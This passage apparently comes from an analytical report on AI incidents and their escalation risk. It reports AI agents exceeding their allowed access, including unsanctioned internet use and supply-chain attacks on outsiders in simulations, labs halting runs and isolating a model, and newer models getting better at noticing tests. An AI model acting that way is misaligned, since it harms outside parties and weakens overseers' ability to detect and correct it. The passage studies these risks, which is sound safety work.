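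Anthropic searched more widely for such behavior after its four incidents. It scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This suggests that serious cases are rare among the transcripts Anthropic searched, provided that Claude is good at recognizing its own misconduct.

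A large conflict would require an AI to withstand people's response as well as attack, so even a reliable rate of attacks would not be enough to estimate the odds of a war. AISI stopped all of its test runs within about an hour of discovering the problem. OpenAI took longer, but also stopped its runs and isolated the main model. No agent in either case had to fight people to survive, so neither case shows how well an agent would do in such a fight.

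No incident so far has grown into a war, but this is only limited evidence that future incidents won't. Suppose there have been 30 comparable incidents, each with the same independent chance of becoming a large conflict. If that chance were 10%, there would still be about a 4% probability that none of the 30 became one. A clean record of that length would therefore rule out a chance much above 10% with reasonable confidence, but not a chance of 5%. Future incidents will also involve more capable systems, so their chance of escalating could be higher.

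OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the investigators agreed in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last one we get. If so, a year without incidents would not mean the danger had passed.

In AISI's simulations, the rate of attempted attacks rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, but fell from 60% for Claude Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the increase among GPT models. Someone predicting the behavior of future models would expect most of them to attack outsiders, or almost none, depending on which trend they extended. The decrease among Claude models is less reassuring because the newer ones also became better at noticing tests.
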